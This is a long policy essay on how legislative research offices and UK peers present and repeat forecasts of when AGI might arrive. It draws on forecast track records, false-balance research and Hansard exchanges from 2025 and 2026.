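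Members may have had reasons for closing OTA beyond those they gave in debate. Democrats had dominated Congress throughout OTA's life, and a new Republican majority that already distrusted the office would have found it an easy budget cut. The belief that OTA had been biased probably explains more about why it never came back. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, quoted in the CRS history, called that belief the most significant reason for Republican opposition to reviving the office. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for a revival, but the final spending act left it out.

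On this evidence, charges of bias weakened OTA, but Congress did not close it over one unwelcome technical finding. OTA's small size also made it easier to abolish. It had about 200 staff, compared with 543 at CRS and 3,250 at GAO in 2019. Among CRS, GAO and POST, only POST, with 13 staff, is as easy to abolish. The duplication complaint should also worry defenders of vague wording, because a member who can learn from any newspaper that experts disagree about AGI may wonder why Parliament or Congress pays an office to repeat it.

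### How dated AI forecasts have turned out

The defenders' best evidence is the record of people who did give dates. Executives have often been too early. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) reported in December 2024 that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk thought the first AGI could arrive in 2025. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions, six of them Musk's. They include a million robotaxis by 2020 and an AI smarter than any human by 2025. The list cannot give anyone's success rate because it leaves out predictions that came true.

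Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, according to Fortune (2026). The forecast does not expire until January 2027. Su's CRS brief found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market as of July, which suggests that the forecast will be wrong if Amodei meant that employers would stop needing developers.

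It can even be hard to tell whether a forecast has missed its date. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 Altman was predicting that AI would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, which looks like a retreat from his earlier date of 2025. But by January 2026 he was saying that AI had already begun to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence. The 2025 date may have been about right by his own definition, though most people would say AGI had not arrived. An office that had printed the date would now have to argue about whether he or they were correct.

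Researchers' forecast dates have also moved, mostly in the opposite direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and fact-checked it. They note that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Grace's survey, the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, a much bigger shift than the one for machines doing every task. If an office had printed the 2022 figures, they would have been badly out of date within a year.

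Experts have also expected narrower milestones to take longer than they did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, about AI progress. Gizmodo reported that the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The experts had put the chance of a gold by 2025 at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

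The same thing happened with much harder mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous open questions as its Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

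In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

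Demis Hassabis, an executive, forecast this better than the experts did. In January 2025 he said his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving a Millennium problem. The problem was Navier-Stokes, and a competitor solved it twenty months later. An analyst who had dismissed his statement as hype would have misled Parliament.

Events that experts think are 10% likely should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little. Several surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, though people remember surprises better than forecasts that came out right. A question's wording also affects whether a forecast counts as correct. Seventeen forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 for AI solving a Millennium problem. Their question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish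 the proof, so Alpöge's collaboration with Claude may not count.

Short-range forecasts of a well-defined number have done better. Epoch AI, a research group, compared 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion.

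These results do not show whose AGI date to trust. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet they were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about AGI by decades, because people disagree about what those scores imply for it. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging forecasters, so an analyst would have very little basis for ranking the camps by track record.

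The newest expert figures have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065.

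The same panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

These are good arguments against printing a single year, but weaker ones for giving no dates at all. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over five years. Experts disagreed both before and after that shift, so a member told only that "experts disagree" would not have known that the forecasts had changed.

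### When other advisers take a side

When an office declines to weigh forecasts, Congress still gets advice about AGI from others. On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The top one was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Cate Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. The commission also wanted the executive branch to have broad, multiyear contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It wanted the Pentagon to give AI development a "DX rating", which would put it first in line for resources.

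Two commissioners defended the plan to Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. Asked whether people could lose control of it, he said there were risks to confront along the way but he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese. Randall Schriver, the vice-chair, was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead. In the published interview, neither gave a date or a probability.

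The commission's plan, a detailed programme with a budget request, makes sense only if AGI is achievable, and soon enough to be worth racing for. A member of Congress who turned to CRS's 2024 defence primer for a second opinion would have found a single sentence of doubt, which said that general AI "may never" exist and gave no reasons. Critics can fairly say that the offices' wording left the commission's main assumption unexamined.

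Defenders can answer that the commission's job is to recommend, and that members know this. If CRS had replied with its own date, it would have joined the argument, and members would have had nobody outside it to consult. Pielke argues more generally that highly political issues rarely lack advocates, so the institutions that need support are those that act as honest brokers.

Analysts who leave out a date can also answer that one would not have settled the vote. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can still reach different conclusions. A member who expects AGI in 2050 might support a publicly funded programme to make it arrive sooner. Another who expects it in 2028 might oppose the programme because companies would build AGI without public money or because a race would be dangerous. RAND's researchers therefore advise planners to use forecasts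 to build scenarios, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan, and to prepare for the serious ones without first agreeing how likely they are.

This is a good reply, but the offices have not done all that it requires. An honest broker would have set the commission's programme beside the alternatives, such as tighter export controls, safety rules, an agreement with China or no new policy, and explained what each would achieve if AGI came in five years, in thirty or never. An analyst can do that without choosing a date. Neither the CRS primer nor POST's explainer connects its remarks on AGI to a choice among such policies. Sarma and colleagues do report the survey medians, and they warn that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years.

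## The argument that neutral wording makes extreme forecasts more credible

Critics think that when an analyst writes that some experts expect AGI by 2030, many readers will find the forecast more credible, even though the analyst has not made that prediction, because an official source has repeated it alongside other serious opinions. Most of these critics have written about newspapers or the European Commission. Their argument applies only indirectly to CRS, GAO and POST, whose published passages on AGI give no early date. But in early 2026 a UK minister twice cited an early date in similarly neutral words, and Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows how peers responded.

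### How a repeated forecast could gain credit

Readers may trust every claim in an official document as much as they trust the document itself. A legislator who reads a prediction on a company's blog knows that the company wants people to believe it, but may assume that somebody has checked the same prediction when it appears in a parliamentary briefing. POST's reviewers check accuracy, but for an attributed forecast they can confirm only that the person made it.

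The clearest recent example of a forecast gaining credibility from the institution that repeats it is a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that the Commission used to think AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, in the text reprinted by EACCNY, a business chamber. She used the forecast to show how fast the world changes and to argue for a more flexible EU budget, but named no source for it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the Commission eventually disclosed that the line drew on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

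More than 70 AI scientists asked the EU Commission President to withdraw her remark about AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. In their letter, quoted in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called the executives' claims marketing and wrote that repeating them without independent verification "undermines Europe's credibility". A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

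This case supports the point about official standing, but von der Leyen's "we" was not neutral wording. If she had said that the heads of three American technology companies expected it, her audience could have allowed for their vested interest, so defenders of attribution can also cite the case. The forecast has held up better than the letter's signatories expected. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad two months after the speech and helped to solve much harder open problems in 2026, so "approaching human reasoning" is no longer a wild description of that year. The complaint about her sources still holds, because nobody in the audience in May 2025 could tell whose judgement they were hearing.

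A neutral list of forecasts also gives no sense of proportion. If a briefing spends one sentence on people who expect AGI by 2030 and another on people who think it is decades away, a reader with no other information has little reason to think that either camp is larger or has better evidence.

The word "experts" makes this worse, because it can include people who sell AI. In a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (reproduced from Hansard by Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Tarassenko described a "wide variety of views among AI experts" about how soon superintelligence might come. He placed the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind between Yann LeCun, who thinks it a long way off, and Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it much closer. Because he named all four, listeners could judge them for themselves. Later in the debate, Lord Clement-Jones said that superintelligence was the explicit goal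 of major AI companies and that "many experts" predicted it within five to ten years. He named none of these experts, so listeners could not know how many worked for those companies. The companies have a large interest in such forecasts because, as Fortune (2025) noted, early dates for AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it.

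Some peers found the warnings more believable because they came from executives. In an earlier debate, on 8 January, Lord Goldsmith said that the people warning of extinction could not be dismissed as technophobes, since they had built the technology. Baroness Cass said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried". On this view, executives who warn about their own products are speaking against their interests. But claiming that a product could escape human control also implies that it will be extremely powerful, which investors may be glad to hear. Combs reports that groups like the Irish Council have accused executives of using fear to persuade governments that they are in a race.

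A specific year also gives people a number to start from, and later estimates may stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This may have happened in the 8 January debate. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened it, said the companies were racing towards superintelligence "possibly as early as 2030" and that there might be only five years in which to act. Cass agreed with almost everything he said but feared that five years was optimistic. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five years, "perhaps even less than that", or over 10 or 20. Another minister, Baroness Lloyd, used nearly the same sentence three weeks later but said only "five, 10 or 20 years", so Leong probably added his aside in response to the debate.

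Fairfax had given no source for his five years, but speakers in that debate only lowered the figure. The Green peer Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle said that there was a great deal of hype around AGI and that a growing number of experts thought language models would never achieve it, but she offered no year and nobody took up her point. The debate does not prove anchoring, since Cass may have believed in a shorter window before Fairfax spoke.

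Writers also drop attribution easily, because a sentence is shorter and stronger without it. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, where the next generation of models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities" towards AGI, with no indication in that line of who expects it. They argue that speculation of this kind shapes policy. The harms they cite include electricity and water use, since the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. They do not show that the Commission would have wanted fewer data centres without the sentence about AGI, and ordinary demand for computing is reason enough to build some. Shrishak also signed the letter to von der Leyen and works for the Irish Council, so he has a side in the dispute too.

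### The comparison with climate coverage

The best-known evidence that presenting both sides can mislead comes from journalism. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four leading American newspapers, including the *Washington Post* and the *Los Angeles Times*, for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 stories they found and classified them by how they treated both the human contribution to warming and decisions about what to do. In a pilot, they coded stories independently and reached 93% reliability.

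Of the 340 stories that covered the human contribution to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human role, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to what scientists thought. About 6% stressed doubts about the human role, and about 6% reported only the human role. Of the 367 stories that covered what to do about warming, 78% balanced urgent or mandatory measures against cautious or voluntary ones.

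In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human contribution to global warming, as scientists did. From 1990 the newspapers' coverage became more balanced, and it differed significantly from scientific opinion in every year of the study. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the growing politicisation of the subject and to a small group of sceptics who became influential spokespeople in the news.

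One of their examples, from the *Los Angeles Times* in 1992, reads much like a modern briefing on AGI. It reported that "some scientists believe" carbon dioxide was dangerously overheating the planet, but that sceptics saw no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. The word "some" made a widely held view sound like a minority one, and the sentence gave the sceptics equal weight.

Two explanations that Boykoff and Boykoff borrow from other writers fit the legislative offices well. The journalist Ross Gelbspan argued that equal weight is a good rule for political disputes but causes trouble when reporters apply it to scientific questions. CRS managers would make the same mistake if they treated a duty to be fair between parties as a duty to be even-handed between forecasts. The communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters described balance as a substitute for checking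 whether claims are valid, which most reporters have neither the time nor the expertise to do. A doctoral student with a few weeks to write a POSTnote is in much the same position.

The blog Inkstain (2008) agreed that newspapers had a real problem with false balance on the science, but objected that Boykoff and Boykoff did not separate what the science says from what ought to be done. To reach their 78% figure, they counted a story as biased if it gave voluntary measures as much space as mandatory ones, though the choice between them depends partly on values. A legislative office needs to keep those two questions apart.

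Inkstain also cited Roger Pielke's point that surveys had repeatedly found that the American public strongly accepted the scientific consensus on warming, despite years of balanced stories. Boykoff and Boykoff counted articles but did not test readers, so their percentages cannot show how much the balance changed readers' minds. Experiments on false balance have tested this directly.

The comparison with AGI fails because researchers have no consensus on its timing that could serve as a benchmark. Boykoff and Boykoff define bias as the gap between coverage and the general consensus of scientists, which they take mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Nieman Reports describes how the historian Naomi Oreskes reviewed 928 abstracts of climate articles published between 1993 and 2003 and found none that challenged this consensus. For AGI, even the wording of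 a survey question can shift researchers' dates by decades. Anyone sorting briefings into balanced and accurate ones would first have to decide what counts as accurate.

The minority view has also fared differently in climate science and AI. In 1995 the *Washington Post* quoted a London weather forecaster, Piers Corbyn, who said that by 2000 people would probably regard the man-made greenhouse theory as the century's biggest scientific gaffe, but they did not. On AI, some of the most aggressive forecasters have been more accurate than expert panels, at least on mathematics. An editor who gave their views less space because of what happened with climate change would have served readers badly there.

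False balance is still possible on narrower questions where someone has counted how many experts hold each view. METR had such a count but wrote only of "some" and "others", which left out the proportion much as the *Los Angeles Times* did.

### The House of Lords exchange of 3 February 2026

The government had been answering questions about superintelligence for weeks, usually without saying when it might arrive. In a written answer on 17 December 2025, Baroness Lloyd cited "considerable debate and uncertainty" and said the government must take the possibility seriously. In the 8 January debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Leong said some experts believed AGI could arrive by 2030 but added, "We cannot be sure". A ministerial answer of 26 January, carried by Westminster Brief, described a continuing debate over whether superintelligence "is achievable". Lloyd gave no date on 29 January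 either.

On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked the government when it thought superintelligence would arrive and what it would do to the country (Parallel Parliament). Leong replied that there was considerable debate. "Some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030", he said, adding that this would significantly affect the economy and national security. He did not repeat the caveat he had used four weeks earlier. The event had also changed from AGI, which on most definitions only has to match people at most tasks, to AI that surpasses them, which Berger had asked about.

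Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI "is expected to emerge" within the next couple of years. She had left out the unnamed experts, changed "could" to "is expected", and brought forward a date that was about four years away. She also credited the forecast to Leong, which made a view he had reported sound like the government's. She then cited the head of the International Monetary Fund, who had said that AI was moving very fast and that nobody knew how to make it safe, and asked when the government would regulate. Leong did not correct her, and replied that the government recognised the pace of AI development and would legislate where necessary.

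Several questions later, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger of Northwood said that "most experts" expected AGI, which he equated with "the singularity", between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He gave no source. His dates are much nearer than Berger's to the midpoints of the published surveys, but he also understated the range of opinion. Researchers in those surveys spread their probabilities over many decades and did not agree on a five-year window.

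Both peers chose a date that suited their question. Berger wanted regulation, which an early arrival makes urgent. Ranger, who declared an interest as co-founder of an alliance of small AI businesses, wanted to talk about government contracts "right here, right now". Leong answered Ranger about small businesses but did not address the dates, so the record of one short session contains two incompatible accounts of what experts think.

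| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Whose view | Doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Lloyd, in writing | None | None given | "considerable debate and uncertainty" |
| 8 January 2026 | Leong | AGI by 2030 | "some experts" | "We cannot be sure" |
| 26 January | Government answer | None | None given | Debate over whether it "is achievable" |
| 29 January | Lloyd | None | None given | "we cannot be sure" |
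| 3 February | Leong | AI exceeds human capabilities by 2030 | "Some experts" | "considerable debate" |
| 3 February | Berger | Superintelligence in "the next couple of years" | Leong | None |
| 3 February | Ranger | AGI in 2040 to 2045 | "most experts" | "if at all" |

Elon Musk had just forecast a world of abundance in which robots outnumber people. Lord Markham, another Conservative, said, "Who knows whether he is right or wrong", and asked whether the government was getting the country's best minds to produce "our own Elon Musk-type forecast". Leong talked about £2 billion of spending on AI projects and £500 million for a unit that backs British AI firms, but did not say whether anyone was preparing a forecast. Markham's request is a small piece of evidence for the critics. He had heard about one set of experts from the minister and another from Ranger, but he still had no way to judge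 Musk's forecast, and he used it as his model.

### How far the exchange supports the argument

Leong was a minister, not an analyst. He was defending a policy aloud, with no obligation to cover the range of views or name his sources, and no reviewer had ten days to look at his wording. A POSTnote would at least have included a reference that Berger could follow up.

It is also unclear whether Berger misunderstood him. Peers often thank a minister for conceding more than the minister did, because doing so strengthens their next question. If she did this on purpose, better wording might not have stopped her, although "one chief executive puts the chance at about 50%" would have been harder to turn into "is expected". She may also have already had an early date in mind. Fairfax had mentioned 2030 on 8 January, and Clement-Jones had said five to ten years just days before her question.

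The 8 January debate offers a rough comparison, because peers had a neutral briefing to read beforehand. The House of Lords Library's briefing gave no date for superintelligence and called it "a hypothetical future AI". Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, praised the Library's notes for including a definition. The peers who gave timescales did not cite the briefing. Fairfax said that he had prepared his speech with the support of the campaign group ControlAI, and Baroness Ritchie thanked its policy advisers for their briefings. The 2030 date therefore did not come from the Library, though leaving dates out of its briefing did not stop peers from raising it.

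Hedges survived somewhat better later in the year. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a select committee part of a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. In the passage he read, the institute wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that how far it would go "is highly uncertain". That afternoon, the headline on *Burnham* (Self, 2026) described AI as nearing a "dangerous tipping point", Burnham's own phrase, and left out the institute's doubt, though the summary underneath said that AI "could" soon reach the point of improving itself. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) kept a "could" in the headline.

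Some official statements lose less when they are repeated without their source. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to the Commons on 7 September, Narayan (2026) reported AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. An MP who repeats that figure but forgets who measured it still passes on a measurement, whereas the 2030 prediction has nothing to support it once "some experts" is forgotten. However, Narayan's figure does not show when AGI will arrive, which is what Berger had asked.

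One exchange in the Lords shows that a hedge can disappear within a minute or two, but not how often this happens. Nobody has counted the attributed forecasts that peers and MPs repeated faithfully. Because Hansard is searchable, a researcher could study this roughly as Boykoff and Boykoff studied newspapers, by sampling AGI forecasts that ministers or briefings attributed to someone and tracing how later speakers used them.

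## The argument that neutral wording makes extreme forecasts less credible

Other critics worry that legislators will dismiss forecasts that AGI will arrive soon if they read that AGI is "theoretical", that some company leaders expect it soon, and that experts disagree. These critics think legislators may keep dismissing such forecasts after the evidence has changed. The CRS and POST papers fit this worry better than the worry that neutral wording amplifies the forecasts, because their passages on AGI contain several words of doubt and no early date that a reader could repeat.

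### When the source is a company

People tend to believe a claim less when the speaker gains from being believed. Psychologists call this source discounting, and it was common in Washington before the offices had written much about AGI. In 2024 TIME reported that policymakers there had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor, but that a Senate hearing with former AI company insiders might have changed that. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said these witnesses had seen the technology first-hand but lacked the executives' "vested interest in painting that rosy picture".

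A senator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to estimate how much to discount a forecast from someone who benefits from making it. Suppose the senator thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. The senator also thinks a chief executive would predict it with 95% probability if it were coming and 80% if it were not, since the prediction helps to raise money either way. Hearing the prediction should then raise the senator's estimate to about 23%. If a former employee with nothing to sell would make the same prediction with 60% probability if AGI were coming and 20% if it were not, hearing it from that person instead should raise the estimate from 20% to about 43%.

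In this invented example, the senator's estimate should stay close to 20%, because a self-interested forecast is weak evidence. Lowering the estimate to 5% because a salesman made the prediction would mean treating his motive for making it as evidence that it is false.

Attribution can also make readers discount people who have no product to sell. When Su wrote that "industry observers" foresaw a post-scarcity economy, readers had no way to know whether anyone outside the industry agreed. Some people outside it do support early dates for AGI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that prediction markets pointed to roughly human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and he thought a 90% chance of that was reasonable (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Yampolskiy has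 a cause, since he wants nobody to build superintelligence, but he isn't raising money for a laboratory.

Executives' warnings about AI meet the same suspicion as their promises. In September 2026, when technology leaders were calling for regulation, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) reported growing scepticism among Republicans about the motives behind the warnings. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence", and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no agreement among lawmakers on what to do. A listener who can explain a forecast of abundance as fundraising, and a forecast of disaster as an attempt to get rules that suit the company, learns nothing from either.

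These lawmakers were reacting to the executives themselves, not to a CRS paper. Their reaction shows that many readers will probably discount a forecast if an analyst names a company as its source, but it does not show that analysts created the habit of discounting such forecasts.

### Whether the discount is deserved

The first argument for discounting the companies' forecasts is that they have a financial motive. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who appeared alongside Yampolskiy, told the committee that it was unreasonable to assume the companies' motives were entirely good, given their goals of growing and making money. Some analysts also worry about what happens when governments believe the companies. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made that argument in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Another reason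 for discounting is that executives have missed dates they predicted.

On the other side, the Center for AI Policy objects in *There’s Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI* to the way respectable organisations dismiss forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. The Center is an advocacy group, so it has an interest of its own. It criticises the consultancy McKinsey, among others, for calling AGI "purely theoretical" and decades away because computers could not yet pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine's text from a person's. Those who agree with the Center can now also cite the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026, which came sooner than expert panels expected.

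One way to test the discount is to remove everyone with a financial stake and see who still supports an early date. That leaves Yampolskiy, Geoffrey Hinton, the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey, who gave a 10% chance by 2027, and traders on prediction markets, although many of these traders are probably influenced by company announcements. So the claim that AGI might come within a few years does not depend on executives, but the claim that most experts expect it that soon loses much of its support without them, and the discount is more justified there.

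### What "hypothetical" and "theoretical" suggest

Gajjar called AGI "theoretical", and the House of Lords Library called superintelligence "a hypothetical future AI". Both descriptions were accurate when they appeared, but in everyday speech a hypothetical problem is one that nobody needs to deal with yet. For example, the Center for AI Policy quotes the business strategist Paul Triolo telling Politico that there was a "weird obsession" with the idea that reaching AGI first would give a country an edge. According to the Center, he saw American export controls as a real solution to a hypothetical problem.

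British politicians have similarly treated AGI as a separate question. In a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley called general AI "something else again and a whole new question" and said he wanted the House to regulate how people use today's systems (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 25 February 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke to the human rights committee about a summit in Delhi and welcomed a shift away from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards the harms people already experience (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

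Narayan's reason was practical. He thought governments could regulate better when they were talking about particular harms. But "very long-term" is also a forecast, and he gave no evidence for it. Three weeks earlier, Lord Leong, speaking for the same government, had told peers that some experts gave a date of 2030.

Cautious wording does not always make people lose interest, though. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, spoke of "potential future risks" from AI systems that might evade human control. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Peers cited him in at least three sittings over the next eight months, usually as a reason to take the subject seriously. Baroness Harding spoke of fears "expressed by the head of MI5 no less". McCallum hedged as heavily as any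 POST author, but he had no AI company to promote, and his job is to warn about threats. His case suggests that who is speaking matters more than whether they hedge.

### Old papers and new forecasts

An old paper can make a reasonable forecast look eccentric. A member who opens Gajjar's 2023 explainer today reads that some experts thought AI could not learn abstract concepts. If the member then hears an executive predict superhuman AI within two years, the executive will sound like a crank. Yet by the end of 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the explainer no longer describes the technology the executive is talking about. Readers won't see this from the phrase "some experts thought", because they usually assume that the experts still think so.

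Outside commentary goes out of date in the same way. Brookings cited the 2025 panel report on researchers' doubts about scaling, and noted that OpenAI's latest reasoning models made up answers more often than its earlier ones. But the researchers answered before AI won gold at the mathematical olympiad, so the 76% figure doesn't reflect that result or other evidence since then.

Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts have moved towards earlier dates over the past five years, so old papers tend to make AGI look further away than forecasters now think it is. Old papers can also make AGI look too close. If an analyst in 2024 had printed Altman's 2025 date for AGI, the paper would later have looked foolish for that reason.

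### Doubt as a strategy

"Experts disagree" may be worse than stale, because a reader can take it to mean that nobody knows anything and that it is sensible to wait. Industries have deliberately encouraged that inference. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American cigarette makers hired a public relations firm in December 1953, after experiments had linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice. The next month the companies ran an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers telling readers that there was "no agreement among the authorities" about what caused lung cancer. They funded research into other causes and pressed editors to report both sides. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product".

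The companies did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe. As long as the question seemed open, smokers had a reason to keep smoking and politicians had a reason to delay regulation.

Some of the same people later cast doubt on climate science. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had overseen medical research grants for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, helped found the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984, initially to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that the Office of Technology Assessment had doubted. By the end of the decade, the institute was suggesting that the sun could explain global warming.

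CRS and POST analysts have different intentions from these campaigners, and different evidence. The tobacco companies emphasised disagreement while the evidence against them was growing, and they profited from the delay. Gajjar had no commercial interest in the forecasts. Researchers disagreed about AGI, so POST would have misled Parliament if it had claimed a consensus on the date.

The effect on a legislator may still be similar, because he or she sees the sentence and not the intention behind it. "No agreement among the authorities" and "varying opinions on if, how and when" are equally useful to someone who wants to put off a decision. An honest author can make the misreading less likely by saying what the experts agree on, as the Lords Library did in its briefing on loss of control.

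The comparison with tobacco is limited because delay served the tobacco companies and harmed nearly everyone else, while with AGI it is harder to say whom delay would help. When an AI company is raising money, it benefits from forecasts that AGI will come soon, and when it wants to avoid regulation, it benefits from the word "hypothetical". Waiting would also be right if AGI turned out to be fifty years away and early rules held back useful technology. Leong made that point on 8 January, when he said that without a shared scientific understanding governments risk "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation".

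### What legislators do with uncertainty

If "experts disagree" favours waiting, legislators who oppose new laws should cite the disagreement. In the British debates from December 2025 to June 2026, most of them did not. The clearest examples of citing it came from ministers. On 26 January, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to regulate superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd began her reply with the "ongoing debate" over how to define it and whether it was achievable. Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that the government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models 18 months earlier and had not yet published a consultation. Lloyd said ministers did not speculate about future legislation.

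Backbenchers wary of new restrictions generally gave other reasons. On 29 January Lord Markham said a one-sided moratorium could let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop the technology first. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. In a 4 June debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Young of Acton said red tape would protect rich incumbents from smaller rivals. Lord Patel came closest to arguing from timing when he said on 29 January that "the timelines are long", but he still wanted measured regulation.

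This supports the critics less than they might expect, although the evidence comes from an unrepresentative group. Several of the members who opened or joined these debates had help from ControlAI or PauseAI, which campaign against superintelligence. A member who had read "hypothetical" and concluded that AGI was not worth debating would have stayed away, and Hansard would not have recorded that reaction.

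Other members used uncertainty as a reason to act. Lord Strasburger said on 29 January that even a 1% risk of catastrophe would be unthinkable in aviation. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, cited leading researchers' call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Under such a rule, disagreement among experts would be a reason to stop building. Similarly, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, told a House hearing in June 2025 that AI "should not be released until we know it's safe".

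The effect of uncertainty depends on who has to prove their case. Doubt helps a company if legislators must show that a danger is real before they restrict it, but works against the company if it must show that its system is safe. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it. Its title urges caution about building the technology, whereas a minister's answer gave the same uncertainty as a reason for caution about regulating it.

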